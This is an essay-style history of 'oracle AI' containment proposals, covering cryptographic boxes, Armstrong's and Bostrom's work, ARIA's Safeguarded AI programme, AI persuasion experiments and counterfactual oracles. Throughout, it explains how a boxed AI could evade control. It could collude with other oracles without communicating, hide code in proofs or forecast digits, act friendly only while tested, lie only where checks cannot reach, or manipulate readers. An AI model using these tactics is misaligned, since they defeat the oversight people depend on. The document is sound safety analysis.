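This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano knew a faster method. The owner first finds the right length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. Then the owner adds random constraints, each of which rules out about half of all possible proofs. If there are *N* valid proofs, about *N*/2^*k* remain after *k* constraints, and another halving search finds the *k* that leaves one. For a proof a trillion bits long, each search takes about 40 questions, for a total of about 80.

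If this had worked, the friendliness test wouldn't have had to be perfect. The owner would have received a more or less arbitrary design from those that passed, so a flaw that let through only a tiny fraction of bad designs would probably have done no harm. Christiano warned that an arbitrary choice gives no protection if a typical valid answer is harmful, such as if almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

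But Yudkowsky thought the AIs could coordinate without communicating, because each could work out that the others were in the same position and would reason the same way. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, described how they might all settle on the first proof in alphabetical order that contains a harmful message, and answer "no" to any question that would lead the owner elsewhere. In the four-bit example, the AI that has to find a proof beginning with 10 could withhold 1010, and the owner would move on to proofs that begin with 11.

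Christiano objected that the AI that kept quiet would sacrifice itself and get nothing in return from the others. He suggested giving each AI a goal that rules out these bargains, such as making its first paperclip as soon as possible. Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the forum, replied that the owner should think of all the AIs as making a single decision. About two years later Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, asked whether the AIs might commit to cooperating before any of them knew which would lose by it. By then Christiano had changed his mind. He answered that he had learned a lot since writing the post, and he added a note to it saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all."

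A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* pointed out that the incentive also required the AI to keep its simple goal while it rewrote itself, and that this might be the hardest part of the Friendly AI problem. Christiano thought a goal like "get the button pressed" was much easier to preserve than one that people can barely describe. Yudkowsky commented that knowing how to give an AI a stable goal, but not yet how to specify a good one, is a completely different situation from boxing an AI whose goals nobody controls.

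Christiano thought his earlier post on the box had held up surprisingly well. In a later comment on that post, he wrote that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

### A textbook of friendliness theory

A commenter on the first post thought that no one would ever check a finished AI automatically. He suggested instead giving the boxed AI smaller problems whose answers people could verify securely. In the most general version, the AI would write a textbook of friendliness theory, with exercises, that would teach a team of researchers enough to build a Friendly AI themselves and fully understand why it should work. Years later, people proposed getting much the same book from language models by prompting them with a future date.

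The commenter had sarcastically added that human beings are impossible to fool, and Christiano at first took the whole proposal for mockery, but it was partly serious. The commenter explained that a textbook is a natural way to pass on the solution to a philosophical problem, and that the difficulty was getting one that did not psychologically damage its readers. He suggested having several generations of researchers each study the previous textbook and write a new one for the next generation. A manipulative passage that depended on exact wording might not survive the rewriting.

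Christiano apologised for the misunderstanding but still considered the book far too dangerous to read. His scheme was meant to deny the AI even the smallest channel to the outside world, and a textbook is a very large one. Having a reader rewrite the book wouldn't help, because an AI that could take over the reader's mind with a textbook could also make that reader write an equally destructive one for the next generation.

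Others found this far-fetched. One doubted that text and diagrams, which people read slowly, could reliably take over anyone's mind, and suggested trying the book on a few volunteers first. Another replied that people had already written books with this kind of power, namely bibles, and asked how confident a reader could be of spotting a hole in the theory if a superintelligence had covered it with the best hand-waving ever written. The first commenter said he wasn't confident at all. He wrote that "the problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms", and said he wouldn't trust such a book even from well-meaning human experts.

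The hand-waving seems the more serious danger because it requires only a mistake that looks like a reasonable assumption, not any strange power over readers. Several generations of honest researchers could copy such a mistake. The exercises would protect somewhat against errors in the derivations, but little against a bad starting assumption. People who review alignment research produced by language models now face a milder form of the same problem.

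### Proof-based work since 2010

Later researchers tried combining a powerful problem-solver with a simple checker in areas where people could write the formula. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats computer algebra systems, programs that manipulate mathematical expressions, as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs can make small errors, such as replacing *x*/*x* with 1 even when *x* might be zero. A theorem prover accepts a result only if it follows from the axioms, and researchers had been trying to join the two kinds of software for years. A combined system resembles Christiano's on a very small scale, with one program finding answers and another verifying them. This is easiest to attempt in mathematics because the questions are already in formal language.

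David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, wanted to extend the approach to the physical world. In August 2023 he published a list of core AI safety problems and how he hoped to solve them, with a link to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. He later launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised statement of the programme's thesis, says the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields.

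The plan was roughly for people to write a mathematical model of some part of the world and a specification of what must and mustn't happen there. An AI would then propose a solution, along with a proof that the solution meets the specification in that model, and a simple program would check the proof. If the AI were designing a controller for Britain's electricity grid, for example, the specification might require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Engineers can write that down, but nobody can write a specification for friendliness. The proof also applies only to the model, and a real grid can fail in ways that its modellers didn't think of.

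In June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the next phase of the machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million according to the funding notice *Safeguarded AI Programme* (DevelopmentAid, 2025). ARIA stopped the selection close to the application deadline. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said ARIA would more likely than not have chosen nobody. Judging by the last four or five frontier models, he expected many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway.

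By mid-2026 Dalrymple had become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann was its director. ARIA now lists the machine-learning part as cancelled and has expanded the part that develops tools for mathematical assurance. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

ARIA stopped paying for better problem-solvers because it expected AI companies to produce them without its help. This fits Christiano's 2010 guess that a machine could find solutions, although ARIA's expectation doesn't show that machines can do so yet. People still have to state formally what they want, which they can do for many properties of software and chips, such as that a program never reads memory without permission. None of these applications requires a definition of what is good for humanity, which Hal's arbiter would have needed before it could approve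 anything.

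## The oracle studies of 2012 to 2014

Nobody has a formula for friendliness, so no program can certify that a design is Friendly, and anyone who consults an oracle has to work with answers that people can't fully verify. This problem was still unsolved in 2012, when the peer-reviewed philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* published *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong and colleagues turned to the oracle because making powerful AI safe in general had "proven to be considerably harder than expected". They examined the ways of controlling an oracle one by one and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

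*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the shorter Oxford paper on the same subject, makes the stronger claim that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs. It argues that an AI with access to machinery has countless ways to escape or do harm, and that a box removes most of them even if it does nothing to stop the AI from persuading people. "Might be safer" is the better wording, partly for reasons Bostrom gave two years later.

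### Which questions to ask

An oracle could help AI safety in smaller ways than designing a Friendly AI. It could suggest extra precautions to people who are building AI anyway, or certify that a less powerful AI is safe to use. The risk of asking depends on the question.

A careful user might ask an oracle a question only if it is specific, people can check the answer, and they can reverse anything they do because of it. "How should we reorganise the economy?" meets none of these conditions, while "Which of these three compounds binds to this protein?" meets all three, since a laboratory can test the answer in a week and throw the compound away if the answer is wrong.

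By these conditions, a question about the theory of stable goals is fairly good, because people can withdraw a false theorem if nobody has built anything on it yet. People should be most reluctant to ask for the code of a Friendly AI, even though it would help most, because running the code is probably irreversible.

Certifying a lesser AI looks more manageable, because people may still be able to switch it off if it turns out to be unsafe. But the certificate is only as reliable as the oracle's honesty and testing method.

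### An AI that behaves well because someone is examining it

Even an honest oracle could mislead people who ask it whether a proposed AI is safe. The oracle might simulate the AI and observe its behaviour. If the simulated AI is clever enough to suspect a test and wants to be built, it has good reason to act Friendly until the test is over. The oracle would then truthfully report good behaviour, and people would build a dangerous AI.

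Here the candidate deceives the oracle, or at least gives it a misleading sample of behaviour, whereas Christiano's readers worried that the oracle itself would be deceptive.

In a perfect simulation, the AI would receive exactly the inputs that the real one would receive, so it couldn't tell the two situations apart and would do the same in both. But the simulation would have to include the rest of the world in great detail and run past the point where the AI is strong enough to stop pretending. A twenty-year simulation, for example, would not expose an AI that is willing to wait thirty years. The oracle would do better to work out the AI's goals from its code, which is much closer to having a theory of friendliness than to running a test.

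### Layers of precaution

The Oxford papers divide the methods of control into three kinds: limits on what the oracle can do, attempts to give it harmless aims, and checks that might catch it misbehaving. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle kept in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The cage is filled with inert gas and surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper can set off, all buried in a concrete bunker. The paper recommends simple precautions over sophisticated ones, because an oracle might hack a very advanced lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs.

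None of this limits what the oracle writes. One remedy is to allow it only three replies, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that it would need far longer to talk anyone into anything. Each reply then carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. That is enough to test a design, where the useful answer may be a single word, but receiving a design a million bits long would take more than 600,000 replies. By then the oracle would have sent as much information as if it had no restriction. The restriction therefore protects people who ask the oracle to find faults in a design, but does almost nothing for people who ask it to produce one. Even a series of "yes" replies that look honest could steer human development in a direction that the oracle prefers.

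Operators could also reset the oracle after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term planning. Keeping it ignorant of the world is less promising, because a superintelligence can infer a great deal from the wording of a question, and the people asking can't know how much they have revealed.

According to the paper, the largest gains should come from work on the oracle's aims, since engineers already have a good idea of how to build bunkers. But training a machine with rewards, though much easier than writing out its goal as an explicit function, makes it much harder to check what goal the machine has learned. Even a rule as plain as "stay in the box" needs a definition of the oracle that covers copies of its code, slightly altered copies, different code that does the same thing, and separate programs that do the same thing when combined. The rule-writers must also define time, because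 an oracle that can redefine duration can change what many other rules mean.

According to the same paper, anyone who completely solved the problem of an oracle's motivation would have a Friendly AI. That claim is probably too strong, since an oracle whose only goal is to answer accurately could still be safe enough to consult. Builders might also try to make an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer, an idea that led to the counterfactual oracle a few years later.

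The honeypot is the weakest of the checks. Operators leave something tempting, such as extra computing power or the answer the oracle is looking for, where they have told it not to go, and wait to see whether it disobeys. This may expose a young system, but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap.

### Checking answers at random

A more promising check uses questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. The operators let the oracle answer many of them, then exhaustively test a random selection of the answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* requires this order. If the operators chose the test questions beforehand, the oracle might work out which ones they were and answer only those honestly.

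If a proportion *p* of an oracle's answers is wrong, and wrong answers turn up at random, the chance that *n* checked answers are all correct is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.003, that chance is about 0.05. So people who check 1,000 answers and find no errors can be 95% confident that the oracle gets fewer than about 0.3% of its answers wrong. The same 1,000 checks are enough whether the oracle has answered ten thousand questions or ten million.

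For most purposes, an error rate below 0.3% would be excellent. If the oracle were predicting the strength of ten thousand alloys, it would make about thirty mistakes. These would cost some money, but engineers would find most of them during routine testing.

Suppose the oracle answers 10,000 questions truthfully except for one deliberate lie. Its error rate is 0.01%, well inside the limit. Operators who check 1,000 of the answers have only a 10% chance of finding the lie. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check 9,500, and then the oracle wouldn't save them much work.

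The operators have a good estimate of how often the oracle errs, but an error rate counts every answer equally, and one answer may matter more than all the others together. If 9,999 of the answers concern alloys and the remaining one is the design of a successor AI, an oracle whose goal is to cause harm has reason to lie only about the design.

Operators who can check the successor's design every time don't need sampling for it and can sample only the other answers. If they can't check the design, the thousand clean checks come from a different population, the questions that people could answer for themselves. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*. Sampling saves effort when answers are hard to verify, but an oracle that wants to deceive may tell the truth only where it believes that people could catch a lie.

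Random checking might still deter an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests that the risk of being caught would push it towards better behaviour. In the example, though, nine out of ten lies go undetected, so the threat works on a calculating oracle only if it would lose more than nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. The operators can do nothing worse than destroy it. Whether that is enough depends on what the oracle wants, and an oracle that could get control of its successor might want that control very much.

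I think random checks are mainly useful for catching an oracle that is often wrong, or one that lies without choosing its lies carefully.

### Where Bostrom ranked the oracle

Chapter 10 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles, genies and sovereigns (and tool AI, software that displays options and leaves the action to people). Bostrom argues that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ little in what they ultimately make possible. A genie that receives only questions is in effect an oracle, and an oracle can write the source code of a genie. But the three differ in which precautions people can take. People can box an oracle and give it deliberately modest aims, while a genie is hard to box and neither precaution works for a sovereign.

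Bostrom wrote that, if nothing else mattered, the oracle would be safest, followed by the genie and then the sovereign. He gave two reasons for doubting this order. First, an oracle gives enormous power to whoever controls it, while people could build a sovereign that favours nobody and resists later attempts to corrupt it. Second, an oracle's goal, such as answering correctly, differs from what its makers want for the world, and building a superintelligence with even a small mismatch of that kind may be unwise.

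In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), the notes for a weekly online reading group on the book, Katja Grace likewise reported that the order of safety is less obvious than it seems. A science writer in the group imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of the oracle and concluded that a superintelligence should be able to refuse a genocidal command. Bostrom had considered an oracle that declines to answer when it predicts consequences that are catastrophic by some rough standard. This would help against Wilson's fool of 2005, but someone would still have to write the standard.

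Bostrom also discussed the oracle's goal in more detail than the 2005 exchange had. An oracle whose goal is to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive has a reason to manipulate people into asking easier ones. He suggested loading a single question before the oracle starts and having it shut down after answering. The operators would reset it and run it again for each new question. It could work from a stored snapshot of the internet and use a fixed number of computing steps. Even then, he warned, a superintelligence might overturn the concepts people used to define its limits, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, and nobody knows how it would then interpret a term like "designated resources".

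Bostrom cautiously supported using an oracle to work on the control problem. He thought even an untrustworthy oracle could help with technical and philosophical problems about giving an AI good motives. If someone claimed a design was safe, people could ask the oracle whether it could find a serious flaw and explain it in twenty words or fewer. He thought they should ask few such questions and avoid dwelling on the details of the answers, in case the oracle used them to manipulate its readers. He considered the relative ease of making an oracle safe a reason to build one before any other superintelligence, but not a decisive one.

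Grace saw a limit to previews, in which an AI describes a plan's outcome before anyone approves it. An AI that is wrong about what people value, and doesn't know how it is wrong, won't mention the detail that would have horrified them. Previews help mainly when the AI suspects that something might bother people.

She also pointed out that oversight takes time. If people have to understand every important decision, a carefully supervised AI may be too slow to compete with unsupervised ones, especially when the supervision guards against disasters that seem unlikely.

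### Asking several oracles at once

Both *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* and Bostrom's book propose putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. Bostrom would give each one slightly different code and information, and have a simple mechanism show people the answer only if all of them agree. Oracles that can't consult each other should find it easiest to agree on the truth, because there are many possible lies but only one truth. Economists call an answer that parties can converge on without communicating a *Schelling point*.

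Bostrom claimed only that this would slightly reduce the risk of manipulation, and his caution seems right. Christiano's 2010 scheme also relied on AIs that couldn't talk to each other, and his commenters found a way for them to coordinate anyway. The Oxford paper's version is a little stronger because its oracles would have different motives, unknown to one another, and so would have less reason to tell the same lie.

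The method also works much better for questions with only one correct answer. Ten honest oracles will agree on whether a number is prime, but if asked for the code of a Friendly AI, they may return ten different programs. The mechanism would reject them all, even if every one was good. The operators could instead have each oracle judge the others' designs, but oracles that overlook the same flaw would all approve a design that has it.

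### The AI-box experiment

All these precautions assume that people keep their judgment while they read, and Yudkowsky had tried to show that they might not. In 2002 he began playing a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers who played the gatekeeper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that gatekeepers would receive $10 if they kept him in, and that he talked his way out in three of five attempts.

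This is weak evidence about how often such persuasion works. There were only five conversations, Yudkowsky has not published them, and no other persuader faced the same gatekeepers. The gatekeepers also knew that the box was imaginary and that releasing him would cost them $10, whereas someone guarding a real superintelligence would have much more to lose. The experiment does count against the claim that text alone can't change the mind of a person who has firmly decided to say no, and Yudkowsky mostly wanted to answer people who made that claim.

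The Oxford paper compares an oracle to a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Such an oracle could seek release by promising a world without hunger or disease, or by playing rivals against each other. Without asking for release, it could also supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful to the economy that nobody dares turn it off. The hidden flaw is the more relevant danger for friendliness research, because the researchers have asked for a technology and hope to find it satisfactory.

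### Measured persuasion in 2026

Experimenters can now measure part of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at Oxford or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Some of the human persuaders were random online workers, who could earn a £10 bonus. The rest competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

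| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours | 9.7 points |
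| AI models | A prompt to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

For anyone designing an oracle, the most useful result is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. This supports the old advice to restrict an oracle's output, but only for current models, and an AI restricted this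 way would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This evidence suggests that a reader who relies on noticing when an oracle seems dishonest would do hardly better than chance.

In the remaining experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, at least when very little money was involved.

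Alignment researchers may be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, had no special reason to resist, and were judging ordinary political questions. Researchers would know they were dealing with an AI and could check claims, consult colleagues and take as long as they liked. But today's models are presumably much weaker persuaders than a superintelligence would be, and a researcher judging a new theory of friendliness has fewer established facts to check it against than a voter judging a tax. Knowing more about the issue also helped participants only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people with relatively little knowledge and 5.4 among those with more.

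Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. As a simple precaution, researchers could wait several months between reading an oracle's argument and acting on it. This would let some of the persuasion wear off, but it wouldn't reveal a false assumption that everyone had missed on first reading.

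## Counterfactual oracles

Boxes, word limits and sceptical readers are all meant to restrain an oracle that has some reason to manipulate people. A different approach is to build an oracle that gains nothing by influencing its readers. This is difficult because even an oracle whose only goal is to predict accurately can gain by influencing them.

Suppose a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise. People buy shares because of the prediction, and prices rise. If the oracle had predicted a fall, people would have sold, and prices would have fallen. Rubi and Johannes use this example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) to explain *self-confirming predictions*, which come true because people act on them. Either prediction would be accurate, so the goal of accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle makes, though the choice matters a great deal to people.

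A prediction can also cause its own failure. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh. The inhabitants repented, and the city survived. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would have avoided Jonah's prediction, though it was probably the most useful one he could have given.

An oracle that aims for accuracy can favour a prediction that causes a disaster, even if it has no ill will. Suppose a company's shares trade at £100 and next year's price will be either £90 or £110, with equal probability, unless a prediction disturbs it. The oracle loses points equal to the square of its error. If it predicts £100 and this doesn't affect the price, it loses 10² = 100 points. But if it predicts £0 and everyone believes it, customers and lenders may desert the company and bankrupt it. The price would then fall to £0, and the oracle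 would lose no points.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who had led the Oxford study of 2012, and Xavier O'Rorke published a remedy in 2017 and revised it in 2018. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. Each question goes like this:

1. The oracle receives the question and writes an answer, and then its operators shut it down.
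2. A random device decides whether anyone may read the answer. With a small probability ε there is an *erasure*, and the answer stays sealed.
3. After an erasure, people wait to see what happens. An automatic system then compares the outcome with the sealed answer and gives the oracle a score for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle gets zero, however good or bad the answer turns out to be.

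Let *E* be the erasure, and let *I*<sub>E</sub> equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If *R* is the score for accuracy, the oracle's reward is

*R*′ = *R* × *I*<sub>E</sub>

and the reward it can expect for an answer *x* is

ε × (expected *R* for *x*, given an erasure) + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second term covers every case in which people read *x*. It is zero whatever *x* says, so an irresistible answer scores no higher than one that readers ignore. The first term covers only cases in which *x* stays sealed and so can't affect the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by predicting, as accurately as it can, what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

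In the example of the company, suppose ε is 5%. If the oracle predicts £0, nobody sees the prediction in the cases that are scored, so the price still ends at £90 or £110. The squared error averages 10,100, and the expected loss is 5% of that, or 505. If it predicts £100, the expected loss is 5. A smaller ε would shrink both losses but wouldn't change which answer is better, so in theory erasures can be rare.

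A counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world where nobody reads it, which is slightly different from ours, and readers have to allow for that. Jonah's prophecy was accurate in this sense, since Nineveh presumably would have fallen if nobody had heard him. A counterfactual oracle could have given the same warning and received the full score if the answer had been erased before anyone read it.

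The argument works only if the oracle cares about nothing except its reward for the current question. A reader of Armstrong's announcement, *Oracle paper*, imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message, because somebody will eventually read it and give the oracle whatever it wants. Armstrong replied that the reward is *episodic*, meaning it covers only one question. If people are going to read the answer, the episode ends before they do. The reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that people give the oracle its goal, so they can in theory give it an episodic one. Later critics questioned this step.

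People also have to avoid repeating a question after an erasure. If they repeat it, they will probably get to read the second answer, and the first answer will then be scored against a world that a prediction has influenced. Another reader suggested an oracle that assumes all its future answers will stay sealed too. With ε at 5%, three erasures in a row happen once in 8,000 attempts. Armstrong expected that a person who had been through a long run of erasures would be very frustrated and behave oddly, and the oracle's answers would describe that behaviour. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeated questions.

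### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a fairly short list. People act on its choice and reward it according to the outcome. Its answers can be self-confirming, but an oracle that picks one of 1,000 options conveys only about 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for a manipulative message.

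In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) explained how a funder could use either design to find the best of a million AI safety projects. The low-bandwidth oracle picks a team, the funder supports that team and a randomly chosen rival for a year, and the oracle is rewarded if its choice does better. With the counterfactual oracle, the funder commits to funding and comparing two random teams if the oracle's answer is erased, and asks it which team would most consistently beat the others.

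| | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Anything, including a long text | One item from a limited list |
| When it earns a reward | Only if nobody reads the answer | After people have read the answer and acted on it |
| Protection against manipulation | Influencing readers earns nothing | The answer is too short to say much |
| What people must supply | The true outcome after each erasure | Harmless options and a way to judge the result |

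The low-bandwidth oracle still has a motive to influence people but lacks the means, so its safety depends on the list of answers it can choose from. If one answer is disastrous but would please the judges when they give the reward, ten bits are more than enough to select it.

People can't easily avoid the limit by dividing an answer among several oracles. If two oracles supply five bits each, each could contribute half of a harmful message. Dividing the answer is safe only if people can check the first half before they ask for the second.

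### Asking for next year's paper

Suppose an alignment team asks an ordinary oracle, "What paper on keeping an AI's goals stable will we publish a year from now?" If the team likes the predicted paper, it will probably publish it, and the prediction will come true. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy could therefore output any paper it can get the team to publish, whether or not its theory is right.

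A counterfactual oracle gets a slightly different question: "What paper would we publish in a year if we never saw your answer?" If an erasure occurs, the team spends the year on the problem and writes its paper, and a program measures how closely that paper resembles the sealed prediction. If no erasure occurs, the team reads the predicted paper today.

If the team asks 200 such questions, each with a 5% chance of erasure, it should expect about 10 erasures. People have to do the research unaided in those cases, but in the other 190 or so they get a year's work immediately if the oracle predicts well.

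The team can't neglect the 10 projects to save money. The oracle predicts what the team would write after an erasure, so if the team would do the work badly, the 190 predicted papers will be bad too. If a project costs £1 million and has a 5% chance of going ahead, each question costs £50,000 on average. A team that could afford ten times as much could promise to put ten times as many researchers on every erased question, and all 190 papers would then be predictions of what the larger group would write. A commenter on *Contest* similarly suggested buying "erasure insurance" that pays out enough after an erasure to do the research properly.

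Even so, the oracle can only hasten work that people would have produced anyway. If no team could solve the problem in a year, a perfect oracle would output a year of failed attempts. Even if the oracle could solve the problem itself, including the solution would make its prediction less like the team's paper and lower its score. It also has to reproduce the team's mistakes. On the other hand, a predicted paper should be no more misleading than one the team would have written itself, an assurance that was missing for the textbook Christiano refused to read in 2010.

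The team could ask for ten years' work instead, but each erasure would then take ten years to resolve. Or the team could read the first paper, ask what it would write a year after reading that paper, and continue this way for ten rounds. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten rounds ends in an erasure and takes a real year. The bigger problem is that each round builds on a paper nobody has tested, so a mistake in the second paper could spoil the next eight.

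### The 2019 contest

In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 on LessWrong for better questions. He set aside $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. After seeing some entries, he required contestants to say how long an episode would last and how people would work out the reward by its end. This requirement excluded questions like "Is it theoretically possible to solve AI safety?", since nobody could say when or how to mark the answer.

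In his main entry, Wei Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, over some future period. After an erasure, a machine-learning model would compare the predictions with the posts readers had actually rated highest. Wei Dai thought this could speed up AI safety research considerably and would be safe, because people would see only posts similar to what they would have written themselves. He warned that the oracle might find weaknesses in the model that measures similarity. Someone asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people, and one suggestion was to predict a private forum inside a research team instead.

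In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong (2020) gave Wei Dai the prize for the counterfactual design. He found that the best suggestions used the oracle "to automate or hasten difficult human work".

The prize for the low-bandwidth design went jointly to Wei Dai, for a way of locating evidence of serious crimes, and to the contestant William_S, for a question that would help people test a plan for an aligned AI. In William_S's design, researchers list possible lines of criticism, and the oracle picks the one most worth pursuing. They also pick one at random, spend a fixed period on both, and reward the oracle if its line proved more useful. With 64 lines on the list, the oracle's answer conveys six bits, and people find the flaw themselves. This avoids most of the danger of reading a superintelligence's own argument. But the method can't reveal a flaw that none of the listed lines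 leads to, and researchers may reward a line that only felt productive. Another contestant, who proposed having the oracle choose the paragraph most worth rethinking, admitted that the oracle would maximise apparent rather than actual insight.

A more direct entry proposed asking the oracle whether to release an AI that people already believe to be aligned. A critic replied that there is no obvious way to reward the oracle for correct judgments of friendliness, so people risk running an AI that merely meets the criteria for the reward. This is the same problem as the missing formula. Random erasure gives people an unbiased outcome to mark, but this only helps if they can recognise the right answer.

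Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger tried to get better answers than unaided people could give. He proposed using the oracle for *iterated amplification*, Christiano's method in which a person answers a hard question with an AI's help on smaller ones, and the AI then learns to match the person's answer. After an erasure, a person would answer question *Q* while consulting the oracle *M* on subquestions. The oracle's loss would be the distance *d*(*H*(*Q*|*M*), *M*(*Q*)) between the person's answer, *H*(*Q*|*M*), and the oracle's sealed answer, *M*(*Q*).

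Wei Dai objected that because the person reads the answers to the subquestions, the oracle could shape those answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Another commenter described an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with an argument so convincing that the reader returns the same argument, and the two match perfectly at every level. Hubinger considered counting only the cases in which all the subquestions also end in erasures, but then people would have to do the whole job by hand. With ten subquestions per question, there would be 10,000 questions at the fourth level. Armstrong awarded $50 for the proposal and $50 to Christiano for criticising it.

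### Several oracles at once

Two counterfactual oracles can together make a self-confirming prediction that neither could make alone, because an erasure seals only one oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays sealed but people have probably read the other oracle's answer. If each oracle predicts that the other will forecast a shortage, both forecast one, and firms stockpile chips and cause the shortage.

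The obvious fix is to use a single random event to seal either every oracle's answer or none of them. This requires every company with an oracle to take part, including those that would rather keep their forecasts private. The same leak can occur within one company, because people tend to ask the same question in several ways. If they have already read the answer to one version, sealing the answer to another doesn't show what would have happened without a prediction.

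In a later post, *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong described a worse problem. Each of two counterfactual oracles could include in its answer the design of an unfriendly AI that will give the other oracle the highest possible reward. If the first oracle's answer stays sealed but people read the second's and build the AI, the first oracle gets that reward, and vice versa. The oracles don't need to communicate, because each can work out what the other would do, as Christiano's AIs could in 2010. An oracle could hide the design in the last digits of a forecast with very little loss of accuracy. A group of low-bandwidth oracles could assemble such a design a few bits at a time.

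According to Armstrong, an oracle capable of this might not do it, depending on how it makes decisions and what precautions people take. A commenter pointed out that building only one oracle isn't enough unless the oracle is sure it is the only one. The reply was that the trick works only if people build the unfriendly AI before the prediction is due, which is unlikely at first.

Another commenter thought the failure didn't require bargaining. In this commenter's example, one oracle predicts share prices, another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the world without itself. In the first oracle's simulation, the crop figures contain the code of an unfriendly AI, which takes over and arranges share prices that also contain its code. In the second oracle's simulation, the share prices contain the code, and the AI takes over and arranges the crop figures. Each oracle then reports accurately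 what would happen if it were switched off.

This commenter's remedy was for each oracle to search its simulation for every process with the same logical structure as itself and blank out their results. He compared it to a simulated world in which the millionth digit of π comes out as 7 in every attempt to calculate it, and even in maths books. This would work for any number of oracles, but he acknowledged that "the same computation" might be hard to define.

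### Messages from a future unfriendly AI

The largest of the contest's smaller awards, $150, went to a contestant called cousin_it for finding a flaw in a type of question he had proposed himself. In his proposal, if the oracle's answer stays sealed, people wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message, which could contain disaster warnings, scientific papers, or anything else people would want to have known a week earlier.

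But an unfriendly AI could take over during that week and write the message itself. An accurate oracle would predict that message, so if there is no erasure, people will read a text by a hostile AI that nobody has built yet.

The danger is greater for the alignment team that asks for next year's paper, because a year leaves more time for a takeover. If an unfriendly AI arose after eight months, it could write the paper that the system compares with the sealed prediction. It would presumably write one that led researchers to build the same AI immediately. An oracle that predicted this paper correctly would give the team advice from the AI it hoped to prevent.

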